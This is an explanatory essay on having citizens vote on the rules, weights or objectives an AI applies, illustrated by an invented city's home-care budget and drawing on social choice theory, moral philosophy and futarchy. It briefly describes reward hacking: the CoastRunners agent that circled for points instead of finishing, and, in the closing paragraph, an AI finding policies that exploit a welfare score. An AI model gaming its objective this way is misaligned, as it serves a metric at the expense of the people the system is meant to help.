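# Voting on the rules an AI applies, instead of on candidates

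## What it means to vote on a rule instead of a person

Voting on a rule is a form of direct democracy. The electorate chooses the formula, weights or principles that an automated system applies, and the system then makes the individual decisions. In an ordinary election, voters choose officials, who then make the decisions. Most AI systems today get their aims in neither way. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe that a small number of decision-makers usually settle how a system works and what it optimises, and that such choices can hide trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, safety, fairness and cost. They want everyone the system affects to have a say in these choices, using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

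An invented city makes the idea concrete. It pays carers to visit old and disabled residents at home and help them wash, dress and eat. Two thousand residents have applied, and the budget covers 10,000 hours a week, much less than they ask for. Every month an AI system predicts how each applicant would fare with more or fewer hours, and divides the hours among them. Someone has to tell it what to aim at, and the city has decided to ask the residents. The ballot has four options:

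- *Admissions*: keep the expected number of hospital admissions as low as possible.
- *Need*: serve the most severely disabled first.
- *Equal*: give every applicant the same number of hours.
- *Waiting*: serve those who have waited longest first.

The rules can divide the same hours differently even when everyone accepts the same predictions. Suppose ten hours are left and two applicants remain. Ana is severely disabled, and each extra hour would lower her chance of a hospital stay this year by 0.2 percentage points. Ben is less disabled but has begun to fall, and each extra hour would lower his chance by 2 points. Ben gets all ten hours under Admissions, Ana gets them all under Need, each gets five under Equal, and whoever applied first gets them under Waiting.

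### Rules, objectives and policies

Each of the four options is a *rule*, meaning the thing the AI applies and the electorate votes on. A rule can take the form of an algorithm, a set of weights or a list of written principles. Admissions happens to come as an *objective function*, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score, which the system tries to make as high as possible. If applicant *i* gets *h*ᵢ hours, and *p*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ) is the predicted chance that she then goes into hospital, the score is

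−[*p*₁(*h*₁) + *p*₂(*h*₂) + … + *p*₂₀₀₀(*h*₂₀₀₀)],

and the system looks for the division of 10,000 hours that brings this number closest to zero.

A formula of this kind is rarely enough by itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical paper from the AI company DeepMind, describes a program trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The program went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The city would therefore want a fuller description, with a cap on anyone's weekly hours, a minimum disability score for applicants, and perhaps a ban on cutting a person's care by more than a quarter in one month. The full description, with its objective, weights, constraints and thresholds, is the *specification*. The resulting *policy* is a complete plan that fixes what the system does in every situation it could meet.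 Residents vote on the rule, and the rule selects the policy, which few of them will ever see written out.

The *voting method* is the procedure that turns ballots into a result. Much of the literature also calls voting methods "rules" (as in "majority rule"). To avoid confusion, this report uses "rule" only for what people vote on.

### Three kinds of ballot

The residents could elect a mayor and let her decide. She would also run the buses and the schools, so a resident who likes her transport plan but dislikes her care plan would have only one vote to cover both. But a mayor can use her judgement to respond to a flood, or to an applicant whose situation nobody had imagined, and the residents can remove her at the next election.

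At the other extreme, they could vote on single decisions, such as whether the ten hours go to Ana or to Ben. The options are clear, and nobody has to interpret the result. But the city makes 2,000 such decisions a month, and residents would have to read Ana's medical file to decide this one. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Green-Armytage describes what happens when citizens must vote on everything: those who study every issue have time for little else, those who vote without studying produce results that are close to random or easy for publicists to sway, and if only a few vote, they may not resemble the rest. Bachmann and colleagues similarly conclude that elaborate collective decisions are usually not feasible while an AI system is running, so people have to give their input as more abstract principles that the system can apply later.

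A ballot on the rule falls between these. The residents vote once, and the result governs about 24,000 allocations a year. Members of Optimism, an online organisation, have voted on complete algorithms in this way. Voters gain a direct say over home care, separate from buses and schools. They also gain consistency, because Ana and someone like her will get the same answer. But they give up the mayor's discretion, so if there is a flood and the specification has no clause about floods, the system will go on allocating as before. They also have to work out, or trust someone else to work out, what a line like "as few hospital admissions as possible" will mean for 2,000 people.

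### Counting 21 ballots

Suppose 21 residents rank the four options as follows. The pattern comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the options are four unnamed candidates.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Equal | Need | Admissions | Waiting |
| 5 | Equal | Admissions | Need | Waiting |
| 7 | Need | Waiting | Admissions | Equal |
| 6 | Admissions | Need | Waiting | Equal |

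*Majority voting* adopts the option that more than half of the voters choose. This works well between two options. Here, 11 of the 21 residents would have to rank an option first, but eight rank Equal first, seven Need and six Admissions, so there is no majority winner. Many real elections would then take the option with the most first places, which here is Equal, even though 13 residents rank it last.

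In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet compared options two at a time. An option that beats every other option this way is the *Condorcet winner*, though some sets of ballots don't have one. Here the Condorcet winner is Admissions, which beats Equal by 13 votes to 8, Waiting by 14 to 7 and Need by 11 to 10, even though it has the fewest first-place votes of the three options that received any.

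His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda also cared about the size of each victory. In the *Borda count*, an option scores one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, so with four options a first place is worth three points and a last place is worth none. Need's seven first places, nine second places and five third places give it 21 + 18 + 5 = 44 points. Admissions gets 38, Equal 24 and Waiting 20. Need wins because it lost to Admissions by only one vote and beat Waiting 21 to 0.

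In *approval voting*, each voter marks every option she accepts, and the option with the most marks wins. A ranking does not show how many options a voter would mark, so the same rankings can produce different winners. If all 21 voters mark their top two, Need wins with 16 marks against 11 for Admissions. If the five voters in the second row mark their top two and everyone else marks only a first choice, Admissions wins with 11, ahead of Equal with eight and Need with seven.

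So the same opinions can lead to any of three different rules for the city's home care. Specialists disagree about which result is right. The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Donald Saari favour electing the Borda winner, while Steven Brams and Mathias Risse favour the Condorcet winner. No method can remove the difficulty entirely, because Arrow's theorem shows that every method of ranking three or more options from people's rankings violates at least one very mild condition.

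### Which decisions need a vote

Nobody proposes a ballot on everything the software does, such as choosing the order of carers' visits or deciding whether to round hours to the nearest quarter. Gabriel, developing an idea he credits to Prasad, divides an AI's decision-making authority into tiers. People may be content to delegate the rules that help it pursue low-level goals. The higher-level rules, its "constitution", determine its fundamental goals, behaviour and internal governance, and need stronger forms of endorsement.

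Gabriel starts from the premise that reasonable people disagree about what is valuable. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could probably not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning, so building her theory into a powerful machine would impose it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the correct ones. Voting is one option he discusses, and another is to use principles that most cultures already share, such as human rights. Voting may lead to better group decisions. It also lets more people live under principles they have endorsed, and it treats people as equals by giving each of them one vote. A vote can also confer legitimacy. A principle can be well justified even if nobody has accepted it, but Gabriel thinks active endorsement makes it binding in a way that justification alone does not.

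These reasons are of different kinds. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare democratic approaches with "epistocratic" ones, which leave an AI's norms to experts on ethics. They separate instrumental defences of democracy, on which it produces better outcomes, from non-instrumental ones, on which it prevents illegitimate authority or coercion. The difference matters because if the city held its ballot only to get better decisions, a panel of ethicists with a better record would be a reason to cancel it. The legitimacy argument would still apply even with such a panel. But that argument also depends on scale. Gabriel allows that less powerful systems may not need this kind of endorsement, and has in mind technologies that make decisions for a country or the world. One city's care budget is a much smaller matter, although Ana has a lot at stake.

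The weak point is the boundary between the tiers. Suppose an applicant needs a disability score of 40 to qualify at all. Raising that cut-off to 50 could deprive more people of care than switching from Need to Admissions would, even though the cut-off looks like a setting to leave to the department. Bachmann and colleagues would have stakeholders decide together on a different kind of number, the minimum standards (sufficiently low bias, for instance) that a system must meet before anyone deploys it. They do not discuss cut-offs for applicants, but the case for voting on a number that shuts people out of care seems at least as strong. A sensible test for whether something belongs on the ballot is how much it changes who gets what, and technical-looking numbers sometimes change that a great deal.

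### Choosing before anyone knows the cases

A much older argument for voting on rules does not depend on machines. People who would never agree on who should get the hours may still agree on how to decide if they vote before they know how the decision will affect them.

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) worked out how a purely self-interested person would choose the number of people who must agree before her group can act. She weighs the harm she expects from decisions that others push through against her, and the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as the required number rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, when she can block anything. The time and effort rise with the required number, steeply so near unanimity, where every holdout can demand most of the gains. She picks the number that minimizes the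 sum of the two, and nothing in the calculation singles out 51%. She cannot tell whether she will be on the winning or the losing side of later decisions, so her own interest leads her to an arrangement that works well for an average member. Buchanan and Tullock compare her to a player discussing the rules of a game before play begins.

Their subject is the voting method. Extending their argument to a rule for home care requires replacing the resident's uncertainty about which coalition she will join with uncertainty about what kind of applicant she will be. That uncertainty is realistic for a healthy woman of 40, who may need a carer every day at 80, or never, and doesn't know whether she will live alone.

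Two other writers imagined choosers who, unlike real people, do not know their own place in society. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) considers someone who judges a society as if she had an equal chance of being any person in it. If she handles risk rationally, she will prefer whatever gives the highest average well-being. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) places the choosers behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they must agree on principles of justice without knowing any of their personal characteristics or even their own conceptions of a good life.

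The two thought experiments can lead to different rules. Suppose five residents' well-being is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. Under Admissions, four of them would be at 9 and one at 2, an average of 7.6. Under Need, four would be at 7 and one at 6, an average of 6.8. Harsanyi's observer votes for Admissions because its average is higher. Rawls gave priority to the worst-off, so anyone who follows him will compare the 2 with the 6 and vote for Need. Gabriel applies the veil to AI and tentatively suggests that people behind it would lean this way, because they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. Voters who don't know their own position can't vote out of self-interest, but they can still disagree about how much a bad outcome for one person should count against good outcomes for four.

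Real residents also vote without a veil. Buchanan and Tullock listed six conditions that must hold before a self-interested person would back a partisan arrangement. She must be able to foresee the issues that will come up, and to predict how some of them will turn out under the arrangement that is best in general. She must dislike some of those results, and know of another arrangement that would suit her better on them. Her gain on those issues must exceed her losses on everything else, and the others must agree to the arrangement. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that the first four conditions may often hold, and relied on the last two to keep people from backing partisan arrangements.

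Both of those are weaker in home care. The rule covers only one service, so a voter who chooses the version that favours her has little to lose on other issues. Buchanan and Tullock assumed unanimity at the stage where people choose their constitution, while a referendum needs only 11 residents out of 21. The more accurately the AI can forecast its own allocations, the easier it also is for the city or a campaign group to publish a web page where each resident enters her age and diagnosis and sees her weekly hours under all four options. That page would turn the vote on a rule back into a vote on who gets the hours, even though most people would call it transparency.

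But a rule may stay in force for many years, and people move between groups as they age and fall ill. Buchanan and Tullock thought this kind of mobility would keep coalitions from becoming permanent. They admitted that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply split between classes, or between racial or religious groups, where one side already has a clear advantage. Even in a harmonious city, a resident with a lifelong disability is in something like the position of the weaker side. She knows which rule favours her and will still know in twenty years, and the healthy majority can outvote her. Finding out how often voters do see who a rule will favour requires looking at actual votes.

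## What calculation can settle and what it leaves open

Forecasts can spoil a vote by showing each resident what she stands to gain, but they can also shorten the ballot. Suppose the city's AI has forecast what five policies would achieve over the next year, and everyone accepts its figures. The city measures health gains in healthy years of life. One column gives the total years gained by all residents, and the other gives how many of those years go to the district with the worst health.

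| Policy | Total health gain | Gain of the worst-off district |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 54 |
| E | 55 | 45 |

Calculation can rule out E, because B brings 25 more healthy years in total and five more to the worst-off district. Anyone who cares about these two goals, in whatever proportion, should prefer B to E. Calculation cannot rule out any of the other four policies, because each switch between them improves one goal and worsens the other. Going from A to B loses 20 years in total but gains 30 for the worst-off district. Going from B to D loses ten in total and gains four for that district, and going from D to C loses another ten in total and gains six for the district. These four policies form the *Pareto frontier*, which means the city cannot switch from any of them to do better on one goal without doing worse on the other.

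More computing power or data wouldn't help anyone choose among the four, because nobody disputes the figures. If one resident wants A and another wants C, they have a *remaining value question*, a disagreement that persists when everyone accepts the same predictions.

### Disagreements that survive perfect prediction

The simplest disagreement is about how much weight each goal should get. Suppose the city scores each policy by its total gain plus some multiple of the worst-off district's gain. With a multiple of a half, A wins with 110 points. With a multiple of one, B wins with 130, and with a multiple of three, C wins with 240. Forecasts of the policies' effects can't determine which multiple to use, but residents could vote on it.

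Adding up healthy years also assumes that people's gains fit on one scale. A morning visit would heal Rosa's bedsores, and an evening visit would give Tom, who has spoken to nobody for weeks, someone to talk to. Even if the AI predicts both effects perfectly, its predictions don't show which gain is larger. Public bodies use conventions to make such comparisons, and Eckersley (2019) describes two of them in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. The UK's National Health Service uses quality-adjusted life years, which weight each expected year of life by its quality. The US Environmental Protection Agency prices risks to life by what people would pay to avoid similar risks. Either convention makes the sums possible, but only because people have decided in advance how a gain like Rosa's compares with one like Tom's.

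Harsanyi and Rawls still disagree when well-being is measured on an agreed scale. Suppose one applicant's well-being is 2 out of 10 and another's is 6, and the same hours would raise the first by 1 or the second by 1.5. Harsanyi's observer would give the hours to the second applicant, and a follower of Rawls would give them to the first. A city that wanted something in between could maximise the sum of the square roots of everyone's well-being. The rise from 2 to 3 then adds 0.32 and the rise from 6 to 7.5 adds 0.29, so the first applicant gets the hours. If the second stood to gain 3 points, her rise would add 0.55 and she would get them. By choosing square roots, or some steeper or flatter curve, the city decides how far to favour people who are badly off.

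Time raises a similar problem. Exercise classes for people in their sixties might prevent ten falls in ten years' time, while grab rails would prevent seven this year. If the city discounts the future by 3% a year, the ten later falls count as 7.4 and the classes are the better choice, but at 5% they count as 6.1 and the rails are better. Part of a discount rate can be a matter of fact, such as the chance that a resident moves away, but the rest is a judgment about how much less a fall matters because it happens later. Eckersley warns that an AI which learns its aims by pooling the preferences of existing people could end up with a "dictatorship of the present". Ballots may have the same bias, since they also pool the preferences of existing people.

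The table also lists its results as certain, but no real forecast is certain. One policy might be sure to bring 60 healthy years, while another has a 70% chance of bringing 100 and otherwise brings none. The second has the higher average, 70, but a resident can accept these numbers and still prefer the first. An AI programmed to maximise the average would choose the second policy despite her preference.

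Some residents will think that certain policies should not be on the list at all. Suppose A reaches its 100 healthy years by putting cameras in the bedrooms of people who have refused them. A resident who sees the intrusion as a harm to weigh against the benefits will lower A's score, but A may still win. A resident who sees privacy as a right will reject A, however many healthy years it produces. The specification would include the first view as another term in the objective function and the second as a constraint, but the AI can't determine which view is correct.

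### When the number of people changes

The comparisons so far have kept the population fixed. Eckersley points out that a system that helps divide doctors' time, laboratory tests and money also affects how many children people have. Suppose a small town could fund either home care, leaving it with 1,000 people whose well-being is 8, or fertility treatment, leaving it with 1,100 people at 7.5. Fertility treatment would produce higher total well-being (8,250 against 8,000), but home care would produce a higher average.

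Both formulas have implications that are hard to accept. Anyone who maximises the total must accept that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average can be even worse. If 1,000 people have a welfare level of 9, adding another 1,000 at 8 lowers the average to 8.5, while adding ten people in torment, at −10, lowers it only to 8.8. The formula therefore ranks the second option higher.

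A cleverer formula won't avoid this problem, because the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that some modest-looking conditions on ranking populations contradict one another. The simplest of his theorems that Eckersley reports uses four conditions, and four steps show that they conflict. The argument starts with a population in which everyone has an excellent life.

1. Make all these people slightly better off, and add a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody has lost and every new life is worth having, so the result is no worse.
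2. Bring everyone to the same level, a little above that of the newcomers. If there were enough newcomers, the more equal population is at least as good.
3. Make every person in it slightly better off. That is an improvement.
4. The result is an enormous population whose lives are still barely worth living. But the last condition holds that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any such population, and the first step could have started from that one.

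The final population is therefore better than the original and also no better than it. An objective function ranks all outcomes, so it must violate at least one of the four conditions. Eckersley argues that training the AI on human judgements doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one of the unwelcome conclusions when the matter is so uncertain and there is so little political consensus.

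His remedy is to leave the objective partly undecided. The system could refuse to rank some pairs of outcomes. It would have to leave at least two steps of the circle open, since settling three would fix the fourth. Or it could assign probabilities to which outcome is better. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the chances of breaking each one add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or higher. When the system can't tell which outcome is better, it could do nothing, choose at random or ask a person.

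These theorems matter less for home care than for a fertility budget, because the proof needs populations of different sizes and the city divides its hours among a given list of applicants. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between almost any competing goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but that claim is much looser than the theorems. Lack of consensus makes him wary of choosing, but it is also the usual reason for holding a vote. Residents who voted to maximise total well-being would still face the Repugnant Conclusion, though they would have chosen it themselves. A good ballot paper would warn them of this before they voted.

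### Whether knowledge and reflection would end the disagreement

All this takes people's values as they are today, but people might agree if they understood more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) bases a proposal for superintelligent AI on the hope that they would, at least in part. In its starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known.

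Yudkowsky wanted an AI to take this reasoning much further and apply it to everyone. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Some quarrels over home care would probably disappear. A resident who votes for Admissions because she believes most old people never come home from hospital is in Fred's position, and a leaflet might change her vote.

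But Yudkowsky did not assume that people's extrapolated wishes would converge on everything. One person's wishes might be unpredictable, which he calls spread, or contradict one another, which he calls muddle. The AI was to act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agreed strongly. Strength and clarity counted as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. The AI would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to steer it away from one. Where people's wishes did not converge, it would leave options open and wait for them to decide.

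That may suit decisions about the distant future, but the care budget's 10,000 hours must be divided this week. If the AI withholds them until people agree, that is also a decision about how to divide them.

Yudkowsky thought direct voting was a bad idea for the present because people's decisions often depart from their volitions, but he expected his scheme to turn into direct voting once people were wise enough. He admitted that the scheme might not protect minorities, since a coherent bloc of 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He still refused to include a bill of rights because it would impose the programmers' judgement on everyone, and he guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the system off.

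Yudkowsky was already revising the rules about how much agreement the AI needed when his essay appeared, and he called the essay obsolete in its own text. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems that it would be very difficult to build and that human values may not converge. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, identifies another difficulty with any appeal to what people would agree to under ideal conditions. People can disagree about which conditions are ideal, what anyone would choose under them, and how much that choice should bind real people who want something else. Robinson's example is Rawls's veil of ignorance, but Yudkowsky's proposal has the same problem, since someone has to choose the method of extrapolation before it can produce any agreement.

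The hope behind the proposal is still reasonable. Gabriel wants any process for choosing an AI's principles to account for the possibility of widespread moral error, because people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal. A single count of today's opinions offers no protection against such error. Giving voters time and information before the ballot, and repeating the ballot some years later, offers a little protection.

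### What people say about changing their minds and deferring

A 2022 survey by Hobbhahn and Landgrebe gives some evidence of how far facts would change people's moral views. They questioned about 1,000 US workers, recruited online and not nationally representative, on eight moral issues. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. About 15% strongly agreed that it is immoral to stop people crossing a country's border, and 28% strongly disagreed. Most of those who did not think early abortion immoral said that even strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious would not change their minds. More than 80% of respondents thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief within ten years.

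This is weak evidence against the idea that better facts alone would bring agreement. The researchers chose which facts to vary, although they first asked earlier participants what mattered to them. Respondents were also predicting how they would react to evidence they had never seen.

The same people were much more willing to accept a procedure. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked whether good social policy comes from each of seven "reflection mechanisms": democracy, world-class experts, debate between well-intentioned experts, thinking for a long time, maximising happiness, maximising consent, and friends and family. On average, respondents agreed with all seven, and democracy was the favourite. Agreement rose when the question described a future society of well-meaning, highly educated people who were cleverer than anyone alive today. It fell when respondents had to imagine the mechanism contradicting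 their own view, and fell further when the issue was abortion. Even then, respondents on average still agreed with every mechanism except friends and family.

This result calls for caution, partly because people tend to say yes in surveys. Most respondents also expected the mechanisms to produce results closer to their own views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more, although the correlations were all below 0.5. In addition, "democracy" meant a representative body such as an elected government, so approving of it is not the same as approving of a referendum on an algorithm.

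*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) also reports a second survey, designed to challenge its earlier finding. Answers to ordinary questions were similar, but support weakened when the questions put the decision in the hands of people with the opposite moral or political beliefs. The losing side in most real referendums is in this position. A resident may sincerely tell a pollster that she would defer to the voters, but feel differently once she knows who they are.

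Neither result came from a survey mainly about AI. *Aligned with who*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises an AI-focused survey published in March 2023. Its 1,000 US participants judged different ways of choosing the values of AI assistants, AI government advisers and robots more capable than people, and they liked the current default least. That is a reason to look for another arrangement, but it doesn't show that people want to vote on the rules.

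### Choosing what to measure

What calculation can settle depends on which outcomes someone chose to include in the table. Suppose the city adds a third column for the share of residents who keep a carer they already know, and E scores 90% while none of the others scores above 40%. E is then back on the Pareto frontier, although no prediction has changed. Calculation could remove E only because someone had decided not to count continuity of care.

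Adding columns wouldn't solve the problem, because a single goal often has several reasonable measures that conflict. Everyone may want a fair algorithm, for example, but Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey of the machine-learning literature that lists more than 21 definitions of fairness. He also cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three natural fairness conditions generally can't all be met at once.

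A version of the conflict could easily arise in home care. Suppose the AI flags residents who are likely to need hospital, and that 50 of every 100 residents in the north of the city will be admitted this year, compared with 20 of every 100 in the south. In both areas, the AI flags 80% of the people who will be admitted, and 80% of the people it flags are admitted, so by these two measures it seems to treat the areas alike. Its false alarm rates differ, however. For every 100 residents in the north, it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 who will stay at home, which is 20%. In the south, it wrongly flags 4 of the 80 who will stay at home, which is 5%. As long as admission rates differ and the AI makes mistakes, the city can equalise the false alarm rates only by giving up one of the other two equalities. More data may reduce the errors, but it won't show which equality matters most.

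The objection is sound, but a more modest version of the division still holds. Once people have fixed the list of measures, they can check the predictions without agreeing on anything else. Even a resident who cares only about continuity of care has to admit that E brings fewer healthy years than B. But someone has to choose the measures, and whoever does can rule out policies before anyone votes. This is a particular risk for futarchy, in which people vote on a measure of success and use predictions to choose the policies.

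### When neither option is better

Someone may study B and C for a long time and still not know which to vote for. One explanation is that she hasn't yet worked out which is better. Another is that they are *on a par*, the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for options that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang has argued that options can be related in this way, and Goodman defends her view.

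Her argument starts with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where only taste matters. You have tried both, and neither tastes better. If they were exactly equal, adding a little whipped cream to improve the pie would make it better than the sorbet. But often the pie with cream is better than the pie without it and still not better than the sorbet, so the pie and the sorbet were not equal. The same test works on the city's table. If B gained one healthy year, for a total of 81, many people who could not choose between B and C would still be unable to choose.

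Chang rules out ignorance as the explanation because you are the authority on how the desserts taste to you. This step is less convincing for B and C, because no resident is an authority on whether 20 more healthy years across the city outweigh 10 more in its worst-off district. A resident's hesitation may be ordinary uncertainty about a question that has an answer. Parity is possible here, but the test can't establish it.

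Which explanation is right affects what a vote is for. Robinson distinguishes between disagreements that call for the truth and disagreements that call for a compromise. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, each person's belief is evidence about the facts. If one wants to ski on their holiday and the other wants to snorkel, there is no fact to discover, and they need a fair way to decide. Robinson argues that it isn't obvious which treatment suits a moral disagreement, or whether to apply a moral principle and set people's opinions aside. If B really is better than C, a large majority for B may be some evidence of that, though the voters may be wrong. If B and C are on a par, the voters can't choose the worse option, but nothing about the options shows which to adopt.

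Chang argues that a single person can respond to a hard choice by committing to one option. This creates a reason for it that did not exist before, much as commitment to a friend creates reasons to spend time with him. The person can also "drift", taking an option without standing behind it. Goodman applies this to AI and concludes that machines cannot resolve hard choices, because machine learning needs an objective function and parity can't be represented on a numerical scale. Eckersley's partly undecided objectives address some of this worry, since a system can leave two options unranked and ask which to take. More fundamentally, Goodman argues that only people can make the commitment, though he accepts that an AI can apply a conception of fairness once people have committed to it.

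A ballot on rules is one way for a city to make such a commitment, and it is better than drifting into the software supplier's default. But Chang's theory, as Goodman presents it, concerns one agent making up her own mind. If 11 residents vote for B and 10 for C, the 10 have not put their will behind B, so their reason to go along with it has to come from the fairness of the vote.

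## Voting on a measure of success and leaving the means to prediction

The residents could also skip the choice between B and C and vote only on how to score the results. The city would then adopt whichever policies people expect to score best. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, designed a system of government on this principle and named it *futarchy*. Voters or their representatives define a measure of national welfare, and people who bet on that measure determine which policies become law. Voters would still decide value questions, such as how much the worst-off district should count, but they would give up their direct say over the policies.

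Hanson assumes that democracies fail largely because they don't use information that somebody has, that betting markets collect such information better than any other institution, and that people can tell afterwards whether a country is rich and happy or poor and miserable. Traders can profit by correcting a price they know is wrong, and those who are often wrong lose money. In support of the second assumption, Hanson cites a comparison in which betting markets beat major polls 451 times out of 596 at predicting US presidential results. But an election produces a result whatever the traders think, while futarchy asks them to predict the effects of policies that the city may never adopt.

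### One proposal and two prices

Suppose the residents vote to score home care by adding the city's total gain in healthy years to the gain of its worst-off district and dividing by 200, with a maximum score of 1. Policy B, with gains of 80 and 50, would score 0.65. A nurse proposes moving a fifth of all visits from daytime to evening. The city opens two markets in a contract that pays the score in dollars, so a score of 0.65 pays 65 cents.

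1. In the "pass" market, trades count only if the city adopts the proposal. The contract sells for 64 cents, so traders expect a score of about 0.64 with evening visits.
2. In the "fail" market, trades count only if the city rejects it. The contract sells for 60 cents.
3. The city checks whether the pass price is clearly higher. Hanson suggests requiring a difference of at least twice the gap between buying and selling offers in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. If that gap is 1 cent, the difference must be at least 2 cents. Here it is 4, so the city adopts the proposal.
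4. The city cancels all trades in the fail market and returns the money.
5. A year later, auditors announce a score of 0.66. Anyone who bought a pass contract at 64 cents gains 2 cents, and whoever sold it to her loses 2.

If the prices had been 61 and 60 cents, the city would have kept its daytime visits and cancelled the trades in the pass market.

For a country, Hanson calls the score "GDP+". His simplest version averages the square root of GDP over all future years, discounted by a few percent a year. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness. His full design also lets traders veto a proposal if they clearly expect it to lower welfare under the definition the representatives will use a year later. This lets someone who spots a mistake in the formula bet that the representatives will correct it.

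Evening visits in one city would hardly change a national score. To solve this, Hanson proposes that the national markets approve a general policy for such decisions. That policy could leave each decision to smaller markets with a local score.

### Replacing the traders with an AI

An AI's forecasts could replace the prices. A contributor to an online forum has proposed an ambitious version, in which a superintelligent AI devises policies and works out which best fulfils people's values. It learns those values by talking to every person and averaging the results, so it needs neither a ballot nor a market. In a more modest version, the residents would still vote on the score. The city's AI would predict the score with and without evening visits, and the city would adopt the visits if the predicted score were clearly higher with them.

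Using an AI's forecasts would be cheaper than running markets and would work for decisions too small to attract traders. Rich residents also couldn't gain extra influence by betting. But traders can earn money by correcting mistakes in a market's forecast, while a mistake by the AI could stand until someone with the power to overrule it noticed. Whoever trained the AI could also bias every forecast at once. The city could reduce these risks by publishing the AI's predictions and keeping the markets open. Hanson argues that traders should already take account of any persuasive statistical analysis, and the same would apply to a persuasive AI forecast.

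### Whether the prices show cause and effect

The pass price predicts the score if the city adopts the proposal, but it may not reflect how adopting the proposal affects the score. Suppose the council has the final say, and traders know it will approve evening visits only if next year's budget is generous. A generous budget would raise the score anyway, so the pass price will be higher even if evening visits don't affect the score.

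The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting the prices decide doesn't fix this problem, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A contract on either coin pays $1 for heads. When trading closes, the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel all bets on the other.

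Coin A is the better coin to flip, but a trader who expects the truth about B to come out before the market closes should be willing to pay almost $1 for a contract on B. If she pays 90 cents and B always lands heads, she makes 10 cents. If B always lands tails, B's price collapses, the organisers flip A, and she gets her 90 cents back. For the same reason, traders may overprice a policy with very uncertain effects. Dynomight also proves that as long as the market cancels bets when the final price is too low, no change to the payouts would make traders always bid their true beliefs.

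Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran the example as a real market and revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. Traders first priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. But the prices were no longer misleading at the close, when they determined which coin to flip.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices mislead in such cases, and he attributes this to new information arriving after traders set a price but before someone decides. He would let the market decide at a clearly announced time and let people with inside information trade. If the date were uncertain, he would hold a separate market at each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

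In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of proposals that would otherwise be adopted. This should give a reliable estimate of what happens without a policy, but he admits that the estimate of what happens with it could still be distorted. Correcting that estimate the same way would require the city to adopt some policies at random, including ones it expects to do harm.

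Hanson's precautions work well in the budget example if the council publishes its budget before trading closes, but less well when important news could arrive at any moment. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices as sceptically as observational statistics, as one piece of evidence. People could ask an AI directly what evening visits would cause, but it could make the same mistake as the traders if it had learned from cities that introduced the visits only in years with generous budgets.

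### Gaming the score

The more decisions depend on a score, the more people gain by distorting it. Hanson recalls the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and made a few enormous ones. To deter corruption, he would have several agencies measure welfare independently and use the median of their results. He would also bar the markets from approving any proposal that substantially changes how the agencies measure it.

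A policy can exploit the score without corrupting anyone. Suppose the city estimates healthy years from a questionnaire, and someone proposes giving each resident her longest visit the day before she fills it in. This would raise the score without making anyone healthier. Traders who realized this would still push up the pass price, because their contracts pay according to the score. Hanson replies that businesses face the same problem when they reward managers or salespeople, and usually manage it. His veto would help if traders expected the representatives to correct the score within a year. An AI that searched millions of possible policies would probably find many more such tricks than a human proposer, as CoastRunners suggests.

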